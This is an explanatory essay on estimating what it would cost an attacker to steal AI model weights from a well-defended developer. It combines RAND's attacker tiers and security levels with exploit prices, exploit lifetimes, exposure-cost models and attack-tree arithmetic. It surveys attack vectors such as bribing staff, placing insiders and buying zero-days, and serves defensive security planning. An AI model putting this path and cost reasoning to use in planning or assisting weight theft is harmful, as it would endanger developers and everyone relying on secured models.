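# Estimating the cost of breaking into a well-defended AI developer from component prices

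## What is being priced, and the attacker tiers it is compared with

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in files on servers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the files can run the model without paying to train it, and needs only enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

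An intrusion for model weights is an operation that gives someone a copy of the weights without the developer's authorisation. The attacker usually gains a foothold on a machine or through a person, moves from there to the systems that hold the weights, and takes the files out. One complete sequence of such steps is called an attack path. Bribing an employee or walking into a data centre can replace a digital step. RAND also treats distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on a model's answers, as a form of theft, but an intrusion estimate leaves it out because it involves no break-in.

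To put a price on an intrusion, an analyst lists what the attacker must buy, rent or hire along a path and looks for a price for each item. These component prices fall under four heads:

- exploits, meaning working code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control (the dearest use a zero-day, a flaw that the vendor and the defenders do not yet know about);
- infrastructure, such as servers, software tools and hardware;
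- human sources, meaning people with legitimate access who help the attacker, knowingly or not;
- operator time, the months of skilled work that go into planning and running the operation.

Analysts use the total to estimate who could afford the attack. If every known path costs several million dollars, a criminal group with a few hundred thousand probably can't afford it, but an intelligence agency can. Analysts also use the total to estimate how much a given defence would raise the attacker's cost, which a security team would want to know before paying for it. An analyst who prices every exploit at twice its true cost may misjudge who could afford the attack, but can still get a roughly correct comparison of the developer with and without the defence, because both estimates contain the same error.

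### The five attacker tiers

To say who could afford an attack, the analyst needs a list of attackers and what each can spend. The usual list is RAND's five operational capacity tiers, OC1 to OC5.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget ceiling | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target organisation |
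| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure, no access (insiders are the exception: much access, far less money and skill) |
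| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources |

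The tier titles are only illustrations, and the definition takes precedence if the two disagree. Each tier includes the capacities of all lower tiers. RAND treats the boundaries as thresholds along a continuum and words every definition as "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the operation described. The budget ceilings cover spending on the specific operation and exclude what the attacker already owns. RAND does not say whether staff pay counts toward the budget.

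The ceilings are unevenly spaced. OC3's is a hundred times OC2's and OC5's is a hundred times OC4's, but OC4's is only ten times OC3's. If an estimate of $3 million could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure lies between $300,000 and $30 million, a range that touches three tiers. The range for an estimate of $100 million with the same uncertainty would fall almost entirely within OC5.

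RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly invests $400 million to $800 million in its own. A single OC5 operation at its ceiling would cost more than North Korea's entire alleged outlay, even if the spending were spread over years. OC5 therefore covers only the handful of operations to which the most capable states give the highest priority. By contrast, the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which would cost about $1 billion at the full ceiling. Such a state can therefore repeatedly attempt an attack priced at a few million dollars, and RAND points out that at least one of many attempts is more likely to succeed than any single attempt.

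OC3 is awkward to price in dollars because it also includes insiders. A senior member of the research team may have almost no budget and no hacking skill, but already has the access an outside group would have to pay for. RAND groups insiders with outside attackers because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment, which is a sound reason for a defender. But a high price for breaking in from outside is very weak evidence that a developer is safe from its own disgruntled employees.

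### Security levels and independent layers

Each tier has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the protection RAND judges necessary to stop most operations of that tier. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but uses weaker wording for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, with multifactor authentication, regular software updates and weights held mostly with a standard cloud provider. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, not laptops, and an accredited outside firm tests the defences. SL3 adds insiders to the threat model. Staff can reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard, the developer runs background checks on all employees, and the security team has at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. SL4 moves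 the weights to physically separate systems with hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and calls for about 100 security staff. SL5 keeps the weights, except for production use, on a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The term "hardened developer" refers to a developer at SL3 or above.

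RAND also asks for independent security layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system counts as having failed. Higher levels require more layers because the developer expects attackers to have more zero-days: an occasional one at SL3, many at SL4, and new ones produced at a high pace at SL5.

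The layer count is the closest RAND comes to giving the number of obstacles an attacker must pay to get past. But it is a design requirement, and an actual attack path may cross fewer layers. RAND gives the example of an unsecured extra copy of the weights, made for convenience. An attacker who finds that copy does not need to defeat the layers around the main one.

Some defences at these levels work without making any component more expensive. One that RAND suggests for SL3 is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour to the researchers who use it. An attacker copying continuously for a year would get about 3.5 gigabytes out, and RAND puts some frontier models at a terabyte or larger. A thief might not need the whole model, since a compressed or partial copy can still perform well, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real one. Copying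 a tenth of a terabyte would still take more than 28 years. The limit doesn't change the price of an exploit, but it makes this path useless, so the attacker has to pay for a way round it or find another path.

### How RAND arrived at its scores

The tiers and levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people: six government information security specialists, six people from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider threat specialists. It used these interviews and the published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised code to human intelligence and armed break-in. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several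 experts said it had been used, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each tier, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means that a single operation of that tier has up to a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the vector, a 5 means more than 80 percent, and the scores between cover 20 percentage points each. Bribing or persuading an employee, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting a trained agent hired scores 1 for the lowest three tiers, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. It is one of eight vectors, out of 38, that score 1 for the lowest three tiers and higher for at least one of the top two. RAND placed the defences against each vector at the lowest security level whose matching tier scores above 1.

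Success in these figures means only that the vector brings the attacker closer to the weights, perhaps as one step of many. More important for pricing, RAND told the experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, except that when a vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that defence was present. A 4 for bribery at OC3 thus describes a crime group approaching staff at a company with no insider threat programme. The figures are therefore not the odds of stealing the weights from a leading developer. RAND publishes no separate scores for a victim at SL3 or SL4, so an analyst who wants odds for a hardened developer has to estimate them.

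The scores are also less certain for states than for criminals, because experts' views converged for OC1 to OC3 but spread out for OC4 and OC5. Some experts thought SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a conceptual centre of mass of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND adds that its assessments may understate the threat, since the most advanced operations rarely become public. The SL1 assumption overstates the threat to a hardened developer, and nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

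### The 2026 report, and what developers aim for

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the scheme to the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpsed screen as well as through a stolen file. The report draws on 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed remotely, and lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how. It defines a parallel set of five levels for know-how, which a developer adds on top of suitable protection for the weights. The two levels can differ, so a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

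Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the 2024 tier definitions, including the exact dollar ceilings, and cite them as such. The later report therefore shows that RAND still uses the ceilings, but it adds no new evidence for them. The ceilings have also stayed the same since 2024, even if the prices of exploits and skilled labour have changed.

Developers' own safety policies take a similar approach. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often define their levels by the attackers a model should be secure against, but had yet to set out concrete plans for the security measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. An analyst should distinguish a developer's security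 target from the measures it has in place, because a developer that aims to stop OC3 may have only some of the SL3 measures, and an attacker pays only to get past those that exist.

### What RAND supplies in dollars

The budget ceilings are compared with the cost of an attack, for which RAND offers only scattered prices. Most of these appear in its list of attack vectors, where they show how accessible a technique is. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform. A subscription to a phishing service that can defeat common forms of multifactor authentication costs $400 a month. A USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control costs $180, and researchers have used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

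The 2024 report and its appendices do not add such prices up into the cost of an operation. They give no price for a month of an operator's time or for a human source inside an AI company. The price range for zero-days is too wide to place an attack in a tier by itself. One purchase at the bottom of the range would use up OC2's whole budget, and one at the top would cost two and a half times OC3's. Any total compared with the tiers is therefore the estimator's own, combining RAND's budget ceilings with prices that mostly come from elsewhere. RAND describes such estimates as common, but cautions that a state that already has the tools would spend far less than the full price on one more attack.

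## Which cost to count: market price, full cost or marginal cost

The same browser exploit costs different attackers different amounts. A crime group that doesn't have one has to buy it. An intelligence agency may have one left over from last year and spend almost nothing to use it again. A government that wants to make its own has to hire researchers and pay them even through the months when they find nothing. So an estimator has to first decide which attacker the estimate is for.

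| Cost | What it includes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | What a buyer pays for the component today | Could an attacker who owns nothing buy its way in? |
| Full cost | Everything spent to make the operation possible, including development and failures | Could a newcomer build this capability, and how large a programme would it need? |
| Marginal cost | What one more operation adds to the spending of an attacker who already owns tools and staff | How often could an established agency do this? |
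| Exposure cost | The expected loss from defenders discovering a tool through its use, which makes it worthless | Is this target worth risking the tool on? |

The market price of an exploit can be well above the full cost of making it, though the two are easy to confuse. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied the records of a private group of exploit developers. The costs they list include finding the flaw, turning it into working code, test equipment, salaries, and rework whenever the vendor changes its software. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart concluded that most of what a buyer pays for an exploit comes from its scarcity and its value in use, not from labour.

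The market price of an exploit can also be below the full cost of having the capability, because a buyer pays only for working exploits it wants. One development team told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits went unused. A government that developed its own exploits and used them at the same rate would pay for about two for every one it used. Some sellers lease exploits, typically for about two years, so a quoted price may buy only temporary use.

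### RAND's objection

To illustrate its caution about states that already have the tools, RAND describes an analyst who estimates that an exploit for running code remotely through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and counts that sum as the cost of the attack. The sum is far above the marginal cost for states with significant infrastructure, which routinely develop and maintain such tools and can use them many times.

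Tools also get cheaper to make with practice. In *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, Smeets points to reused code, specialised teams and lessons carried over from one tool to the next. The Shamoon virus, which wiped 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, contained at least four significant coding errors, and Smeets notes that Iranian coding has improved a good deal since. But he adds that cyber weapons stay effective only briefly, so a state has to keep producing them. The marginal cost is low only because the state pays for that production whether or not it attacks anyone.

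RAND is right about the money a state spends on one more attack. But if an estimator enters zero for every tool the attacker owns, even the most valuable exploit will look free to use.

### What an attacker loses by using a tool it owns

An exploit the attacker already owns still has an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the attacker could have done with it. If an AI developer's security team catches the exploit and reports it, the vendor fixes the flaw, and the attacker loses access to every other target that installs the fix.

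Axelrod and Iliev model this with two probabilities in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*. Persistence (P) is the chance that a tool will still work in the next period, say a year later, if its owner doesn't use it now. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work if the owner does use it. An owner who attacks now gains whatever is at stake today but raises the chance of losing the tool by P − S. The exposure cost is therefore (P − S) times the tool's future value, discounted to the present, and attacking is worthwhile when today's stakes are greater than that cost.

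For example, suppose each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain now. Suppose also that using the tool cuts its chance of surviving the year from 90 percent to 45 percent. Axelrod and Iliev's equation then gives the tool a value of about 6.5 under the best policy. The exposure cost is 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.5, or about 2.6, so the owner should attack only when the stakes are 3 or more. A state that rates a leading model's weights as a 6 would attack, although it would prefer to use a less valuable tool if that was enough.

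The future value of a secret tool is very hard for an outsider to estimate. The cost of replacing it is easier, and an owner who can get a substitute in time loses no more than that. This gives a formula an estimator can use:

**cost charged = direct outlay + q × R**

Here q is the chance that one use exposes the tool, and R is the cost of replacing it. If R is $2.5 million, the top of RAND's price range for a zero-day, and q is 0.1, the exposure cost is $250,000. The estimator then adds the attacker's direct spending on the operation. For the $500,000 Chrome exploit, the exposure cost would be $50,000 at the same q. Both figures are a tenth of the purchase price, which supports RAND's objection, but neither is close to zero.

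Spreading the tool's purchase price over its expected life gives the same figure. If each use has a 0.1 chance of exposing the tool, it lasts ten uses on average, counting the one that exposes it, and $2.5 million spread over ten uses is $250,000 per use. This measures the same loss as the exposure cost, so an estimator who adds the two and arrives at $500,000 has counted that loss twice.

The two methods give exactly the same figure only if nothing but use can end a tool's life. Suppose the owner uses the tool once a year, and there is also a 6 percent chance each year that someone else finds the flaw. The tool then lasts for about 6.5 uses, which works out to about $385,000 per use. About $135,000 of that is the cost of keeping the tool ready. The attacker would pay this even if it did not attack this developer, so it counts toward the full cost of the programme but not the marginal cost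 of the attack.

The formula fits an attacker who already owns the tool. A crime group that buys a $2.5 million exploit has the same expected loss of $250,000, because the tool has a 90 percent chance of still working after one use. But the group must first pay the full $2.5 million, which exceeds RAND's $1 million ceiling for an OC3 operation. The estimator should therefore enter the market price for an attacker who has to buy, and leave out the exposure cost. An owner's exposure cost is best shown on a separate line, because RAND's ceilings don't count tools the attacker already has.

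### How likely one use is to expose a tool

Nobody has published a good measurement of q. Axelrod and Iliev suggest using the average length of a zero-day attack, 312 days, as a benchmark. If the risk of discovery is the same every day, an attacker who uses an exploit for 30 days has about a 9 percent chance of exposing it, and one who uses it for six months about 44 percent. With R at $2.5 million, the exposure cost would be roughly $230,000 in the first case and $1.1 million in the second. An attacker who needs the exploit only to get in, and relies on other access afterwards, runs the risk for less time.

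The 312-day average can include only attacks that somebody eventually caught, so it probably makes discovery look faster than it is. Individual cases also vary widely. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, used four zero-days and avoided detection for 17 months. Saudi Aramco noticed the 2012 attack promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Those attackers wanted to destroy data, which is hard to miss, while a thief copying weights has good reason to avoid being noticed.

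The cost of using an exploit also depends on the target. Axelrod and Iliev expect the same tool to have less Stealth against a well-protected target than against a careless one, so a hardened developer that monitors its systems closely raises the cost of an attack even if the exploit's market price doesn't change. If better monitoring raised q from 0.1 to 0.3, the exposure cost of a $2.5 million tool would rise from $250,000 to $750,000. An estimate based only on market prices would leave out this increase.

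### How long exploits last

There is better evidence on how long exploits last overall. Ablon and Bogart's records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. By March 2016, about 40 percent were dead, meaning someone had publicly disclosed a flaw the exploit relied on. Another 38 percent relied on flaws that were still publicly unknown. For the rest, either the status was uncertain or the vendor had accidentally removed the flaw while rewriting its code.

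Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from the 127 exploits that were clearly alive or dead and had a known discovery date. The median life was 5.07 years after discovery by the exploit's developers. A quarter died within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.39 to 8.84. Because many of the exploits were still alive when the data ended, the average depends on a model with a constant risk of death. Neither the type of flaw nor the platform predicted a long or short life, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

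The group had bought nine exploits from outsiders, and these seemed to die sooner. The seven that died lasted about 1.4 years on average. Ablon and Bogart suggest this may be an argument for developing exploits in-house, but seven is a very small sample.

They also estimated how often other people find the same flaw. If the owner of a stockpile removes dead exploits once a year, others will have found and disclosed a median of 5.76 percent of the stockpile by the end of each year. An estimator shouldn't use this figure as the yearly chance that a tool dies, because the model behind the 6.9-year average implies a chance of about 13.5 percent. The two calculations use different sets of exploits, and the lower figure is a median across years rather than a mean.

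None of this measures q. The researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed attributed most exploit deaths to changes in the software and fewer to independent rediscovery. None attributed a death to a customer's operation, but sellers don't see whether, when or how customers use an exploit. The data are therefore better evidence about Persistence than about Stealth.

At least one exploit seller thought Ablon and Bogart's exploit lifetimes were much too long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the firm Exodus, put the average closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. He added that patching and disclosure had become much more common in the preceding five years or so. His estimate is based on experience, not a published dataset, but Ablon and Bogart's data come from a single group, and another group's exploits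 could easily have shorter lives.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also describes the dataset as small and potentially idiosyncratic, and adds that it measures how often flaws become public, not how often rival agencies find them in secret. That is a serious gap for a government deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw. It matters less for a cost estimate, because a rival's secret discovery doesn't make the tool worthless unless the rival exposes the flaw by using it.

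### The Marine Corps model

RAND researchers have also estimated the cost of keeping a stock of working tools for the US Marine Corps' Joint Cyber Weapons programme. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, extends a model from RAND's *A Cost Estimating Framework for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*. In the extended model, the programme develops 20 capabilities a year for five years and aims to have at least five working at all times. Three quarters of the capabilities are exploits. The others are implants, which maintain the access an exploit has gained, and payloads, which carry out the purpose of the attack.

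The researchers ran nine scenarios, combining three assumptions about how long capabilities last with three levels of complexity. In the six scenarios with longer lifetimes, the programme cost about $125 million to $375 million over five years. The other three assumed that capabilities stop working after every minor software update. The programme then had to develop 200 capabilities instead of 100 to keep five working, and the cost reached about $625 million at the highest complexity.

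The main range, spread evenly over time, is $25 million to $75 million a year, or 2.5 to 7.5 times RAND's ceiling for a single OC4 operation. The two figures are compatible because the ceiling leaves out resources the attacker already has. A newcomer would have to build something like the whole programme before its first attack, while an agency that already runs one pays only the marginal cost of the operation.

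The dollar figures are weaker evidence than they look because they use a market price in place of full cost. Tierney and colleagues had no public data on what exploits cost to develop, so they used the payouts of $10,000 to $2.5 million advertised by Zerodium, a company that buys exploits. From that range they took about $630,000 for a simple exploit and $1.9 million for a complex one, and they assumed that an implant costs four times as much as an exploit. They describe the costs as rough order-of-magnitude estimates meant to show that the model works.

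Their lifetimes are also far shorter than Ablon and Bogart's. Across 233 known flaws, the average was 126 days for desktop software, 132 days for phones and 1,115 days for enterprise IT infrastructure such as mail servers, though the last figure comes from only ten flaws. Part of the gap comes from the method. Tierney and colleagues measure from the last major update before discovery, even though the flaw may be older, and they include only flaws that someone found and patched. Ablon and Bogart's sample includes exploits that were still secret when the data ended. The Marine Corps figures therefore probably understate how long flaws in a secret stockpile last.

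### What shorter lifetimes do to q and R

Suppose an attacker will next need its tool in a year, that one use now has a 10 percent chance of exposing it, and that a replacement costs $2.5 million. The table compares Ablon and Bogart's average lifetime with Brown's, assuming a constant risk of losing the tool for other reasons.

| Average life without exposure | Chance an unused tool survives the year | Exposure cost of one use now | Yearly cost of keeping one working tool |
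|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 87% | $216,000 | $362,000 |
| 1 year | 37% | $92,000 | $2.5 million |

With the shorter life, the exposure cost falls by more than half, because the attacker would probably have lost the tool anyway. The amount by which use lowers the tool's chance of surviving the year, q, drops from about 0.087 to 0.037. But the yearly cost of keeping a working tool rises almost sevenfold. Shorter lifetimes make it harder for a newcomer to stay in the business, but they give an agency that already has a tool less reason to save it. If the attacker needs the tool again next week, the exposure cost stays close to $250,000 with either lifetime.

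However, if lifetimes shorten because defenders get better at catching exploits in use, q rises and each attack costs the owner more. An estimator who reads that exploit lifetimes are getting shorter needs to know why before changing q.

R can move in either direction. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) found that exploiting zero-days is becoming harder and more expensive, which would raise R. The Atlantic Council also reports that independent researchers increasingly find the same flaws, so a government can almost never be sure that its capability is unique. A replacement may then cost more and not last as long.

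AI is now speeding up the discovery of flaws, including old ones. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity chief at the US National Security Agency, reports in Joyce Cyber's *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found decades-old bugs in the Linux kernel. Lifetimes measured between 2002 and 2016 are therefore a poor guide to how long a flaw will stay hidden today. Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that if defenders found every flaw, attackers would have no zero-days left. He leaves open whether that will happen, since each new generation of models may keep finding more elaborate flaws.

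In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an owner who expects a tool to stop working soon should use it even when the stakes are low. The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* applies this reasoning to AI but lists several reasons it might not hold. For example, attackers who expect to get their own AI tools may value their current stock less and feel less urgency to use it. But cheap replacements would also lower R, so those attackers would have less to lose from using an exploit on a closely watched target.

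## Adding up the steps of an operation

Estimators usually combine component prices into a total using an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of the field, traces the idea to the threat logic trees Weiss introduced in 1991. Those resemble the fault trees safety engineers use to work out how a machine could fail.

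Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, gave two rules for putting costs on the diagram. Where the attacker needs every step, the costs add. Where any one of several steps will do, only the cheapest counts. Applied from the bottom of the tree to the top, the rules give this:

**cost of the attack = the sum of the prices along the cheapest path**

In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting the safe open, learning the combination or arranging for a faulty installation. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably because the thief can hire thugs to threaten the person for that much. Raising the price of one component by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of the attack by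 only $40,000.

The same tree can give different totals for different attackers. Schneier points out that organised criminals will risk jail, while bored graduate students usually won't try bribery or blackmail. An estimator comparing an AI developer with RAND's tiers should therefore remove the branches each tier can't use and find that tier's cheapest remaining path.

### Steps that serve two purposes

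The adding rule goes wrong if one step appears in two places on the tree. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of a theft from a bank account. The thief can use a stolen card at a cash machine, or log in to online banking with a username and a password, both of which the thief can get by phishing. If the estimator charges for phishing twice, the cash machine is the cheapest route at 90 units, but if the estimator charges for it once, online banking is cheaper, at 80. Counting the step twice therefore raises the total and points the defender to the wrong route. An intruder at an AI developer could likewise use one compromised laptop to reach several systems, but would pay to compromise it only once.

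Copae and colleagues also price the defences. In the version that counts phishing twice, covering the keypad costs the defender 30 units and raises the cost of the thief's cheapest attack from 90 to 150. Adding text-message authentication for another 20 units raises it only to 165, because the thief goes back to the cash machine and uses a hidden camera. None of the best combinations of defences includes strong passwords.

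Large trees with shared steps can be slow to solve. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that finding a minimal successful attack is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree. In practice, solving time is rarely the obstacle. Copae and colleagues' program handled trees of up to 325 nodes in under half an hour on a desktop computer. Making sure the tree is complete is much harder.

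### Paths missing from the tree

If the estimator leaves out the cheapest path, the total comes out too high. Leaving out any other path makes no difference. So even if the individual prices are as likely to be too high as too low, an incomplete tree biases the estimate towards making the developer look safer than it is.

*Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1996) shows how much one path can matter. It measures the time an ordinary user of a Unix system would need to take over a particular account. The direct attack takes a week on average. Including every path lowers the average to about two days, mainly because of a six-step route through five other accounts. An estimate based only on the direct attack would be more than three times as long as the average over all paths.

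Schneier advises having other people extend the attack tree, possibly over several months, and admits there is always a chance of forgetting an attack. The attacker may also have a better tree. RAND advises developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, perhaps because they have spent more time researching the system than its builders have.

Uncertain prices have a similar effect even if the tree is complete. Suppose each of two paths is equally likely to cost $1 million or $3 million, independently of the other. Each costs $2 million on average, so the estimator reports $2 million. But there is a three in four chance that at least one path costs $1 million, and an attacker who can find out which is cheaper will pay $1.5 million on average.

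Real attackers don't always find the cheapest path. Dacier and colleagues assume that intruders see only the next available steps and may start down an expensive path. The cost of the cheapest path is therefore best read as what a well-informed attacker would pay. It is reasonable to assume that an intelligence agency that has studied the developer for a year is well informed, but less so for a criminal group new to the target.

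### Cost to break

A company can also pay other people to look for the cheap paths. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a product's security by its cost to break, "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. On this view, the market price of defeating a system measures its strength.

Schechter proposes finding that price by offering rewards. If someone sells a working exploit for a reward of $50,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same sum, so the cost to break is at most $50,000. To get a lower limit, a company offers a reward for every new flaw in its product and fixes each one reported, until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have a reason to report it, so the cost to break is at least the reward.

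The lower limit holds only if people have looked for flaws and prefer the reward to a better offer from someone else. It also covers only the product, so a reward for browser flaws gives no information about the cost of bribing an employee or about a forgotten copy of the weights on another server. Because Schechter defines the cost to break as the cost to "anyone", it is a single figure set by whoever can do it most cheaply, whereas a comparison with RAND's tiers needs a figure for each attacker.

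For an AI developer, the cost to break is most useful for pricing individual software steps in the tree. Even for those steps, an attacker doesn't have to recover the full cost from one theft. Schechter notes that a system costing $1,000 to break can protect $100 only if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

### When steps can fail

The total so far covers one successful attempt at each step. In a real operation, staff ignore phishing messages, exploits crash and recruits change their minds, and the attacker pays for the failed attempts too.

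Suppose an operation has three steps, each of which costs 1 unit to try and succeeds half the time. Adding the costs gives 3 units, which pays for one try at each step. That is enough only if all three tries succeed, which happens one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½).

Now suppose the attacker keeps the ground it has gained, and only has to repeat the step that failed. Let E be the expected cost of completing one step. The attacker pays 1 for the first try, and half the time is left exactly where it started:

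E = 1 + ½E, so E = 2

Three steps at 2 units each cost **6**.

If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the later steps become much more expensive. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the expected costs of completing the first one, two and three steps. To complete the third, the attacker must complete the first two, at a cost of E₂, and then pay 1 to try the third. Half the time the try fails and the whole job begins again:

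E₃ = E₂ + 1 + ½E₃, so E₃ = 2(E₂ + 1)

The same reasoning gives E₂ = 2(E₁ + 1), and E₁ is 2 as before, so E₂ is 6 and E₃ is 2(6 + 1) = 14. Counting complete runs gives the same answer. The attacker always pays for the first step, reaches the second half the time and the third a quarter of the time, so a run costs 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 on average. One run in eight succeeds, so the expected cost of a success is 8 × 1.75 = 14.

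Most intrusions fall between the two cases. A stolen password keeps working until someone changes it, but a security team that notices an intruder may change all the passwords and rebuild the machines. If half of the failures send the attacker back to the start, the expected cost is 9.5. A developer can therefore make an attack more expensive by responding quickly, even if each step stays as easy and cheap as before.

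The order of the steps also matters when failure means starting again. Suppose one step costs 10 and always works, and another costs 1 and works half the time. An attacker pays 12 on average if the risky step can come first, and 22 if the expensive step has to come first.

These calculations assume that each new try costs as much as the first. This is true of an operator's time but often not of tools. If an exploit costs $1 million to buy and $100,000 to use, and works half the time, the expected cost is $1.2 million. Doubling the full $1.1 million would give $2.2 million, which is right only if every failure destroys the exploit. An estimator should therefore divide each component into what the attacker buys once and what it pays for at every attempt. For an attacker that already owns the exploit, the exposure cost should include the chance of losing it.

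The chance of failure can also change which path is cheapest. In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues consider a competitor who wants to steal a software company's source code. They add the costs and multiply the chances of success when the attacker needs several steps. They based the example on a real company but changed all the numbers, so only the method can be reused here. The last column divides the total cost by the chance of success.

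| Way of stealing the code | Outlay | Chance of success | Outlay per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe a programmer | $1,000,000 | 9% | $11.1 million |
| Attack over the network | $11,000 | 0.27% | $4.1 million |
| Hire a robber | $101,000 | 45% | $224,000 |

Schneier's rule would select the network attack, which almost always fails. Buldas and colleagues rank the options by expected profit, including the penalties for getting caught, and find that robbery is the most profitable. They then consider a $2 million protection package that halves the robber's chance of breaking in. An attempt still costs $101,000, so the package looks useless if we only add up the prices of the steps, but the average cost per successful robbery doubles to about $449,000.

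### The chance of success within a budget

An expected cost averages over lucky and unlucky attackers, and an unlucky one may run out of money. To compare an attack with a budget ceiling, an estimator needs the probability that the attacker succeeds within that budget.

If one attempt at the whole operation costs c, a budget B pays for n = B/c attempts, rounded down. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and:

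**chance of success within the budget = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose an attempt costs $2 million and has a 20 percent chance of success. The expected cost of a success is $2 million ÷ 0.2, or $10 million, the same as RAND's ceiling for an OC4 operation. That budget pays for five attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

A third of attackers with $10 million would fail, even though their budget equals the expected cost. The expected cost is that high because a few unlucky attackers would need ten or fifteen attempts, though most would need fewer than five. An attacker with $10 million who stops at the first success or when the money runs out spends about $6.7 million on average.

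| Budget | Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 | 20% |
| $6 million | 3 | 49% |
| $10 million | 5 | 67% |
| $22 million | 11 | 91% |

An attacker thus has about an even chance of success with $6 million but needs $22 million for a 90 percent chance. Any cost estimate for an attack should therefore include the chance of success at that cost. RAND's tiers also limit time. An OC4 operation lasts a year, so if each attempt takes three months, the attacker can make only four and has at most a 59 percent chance of success, even with money left over.

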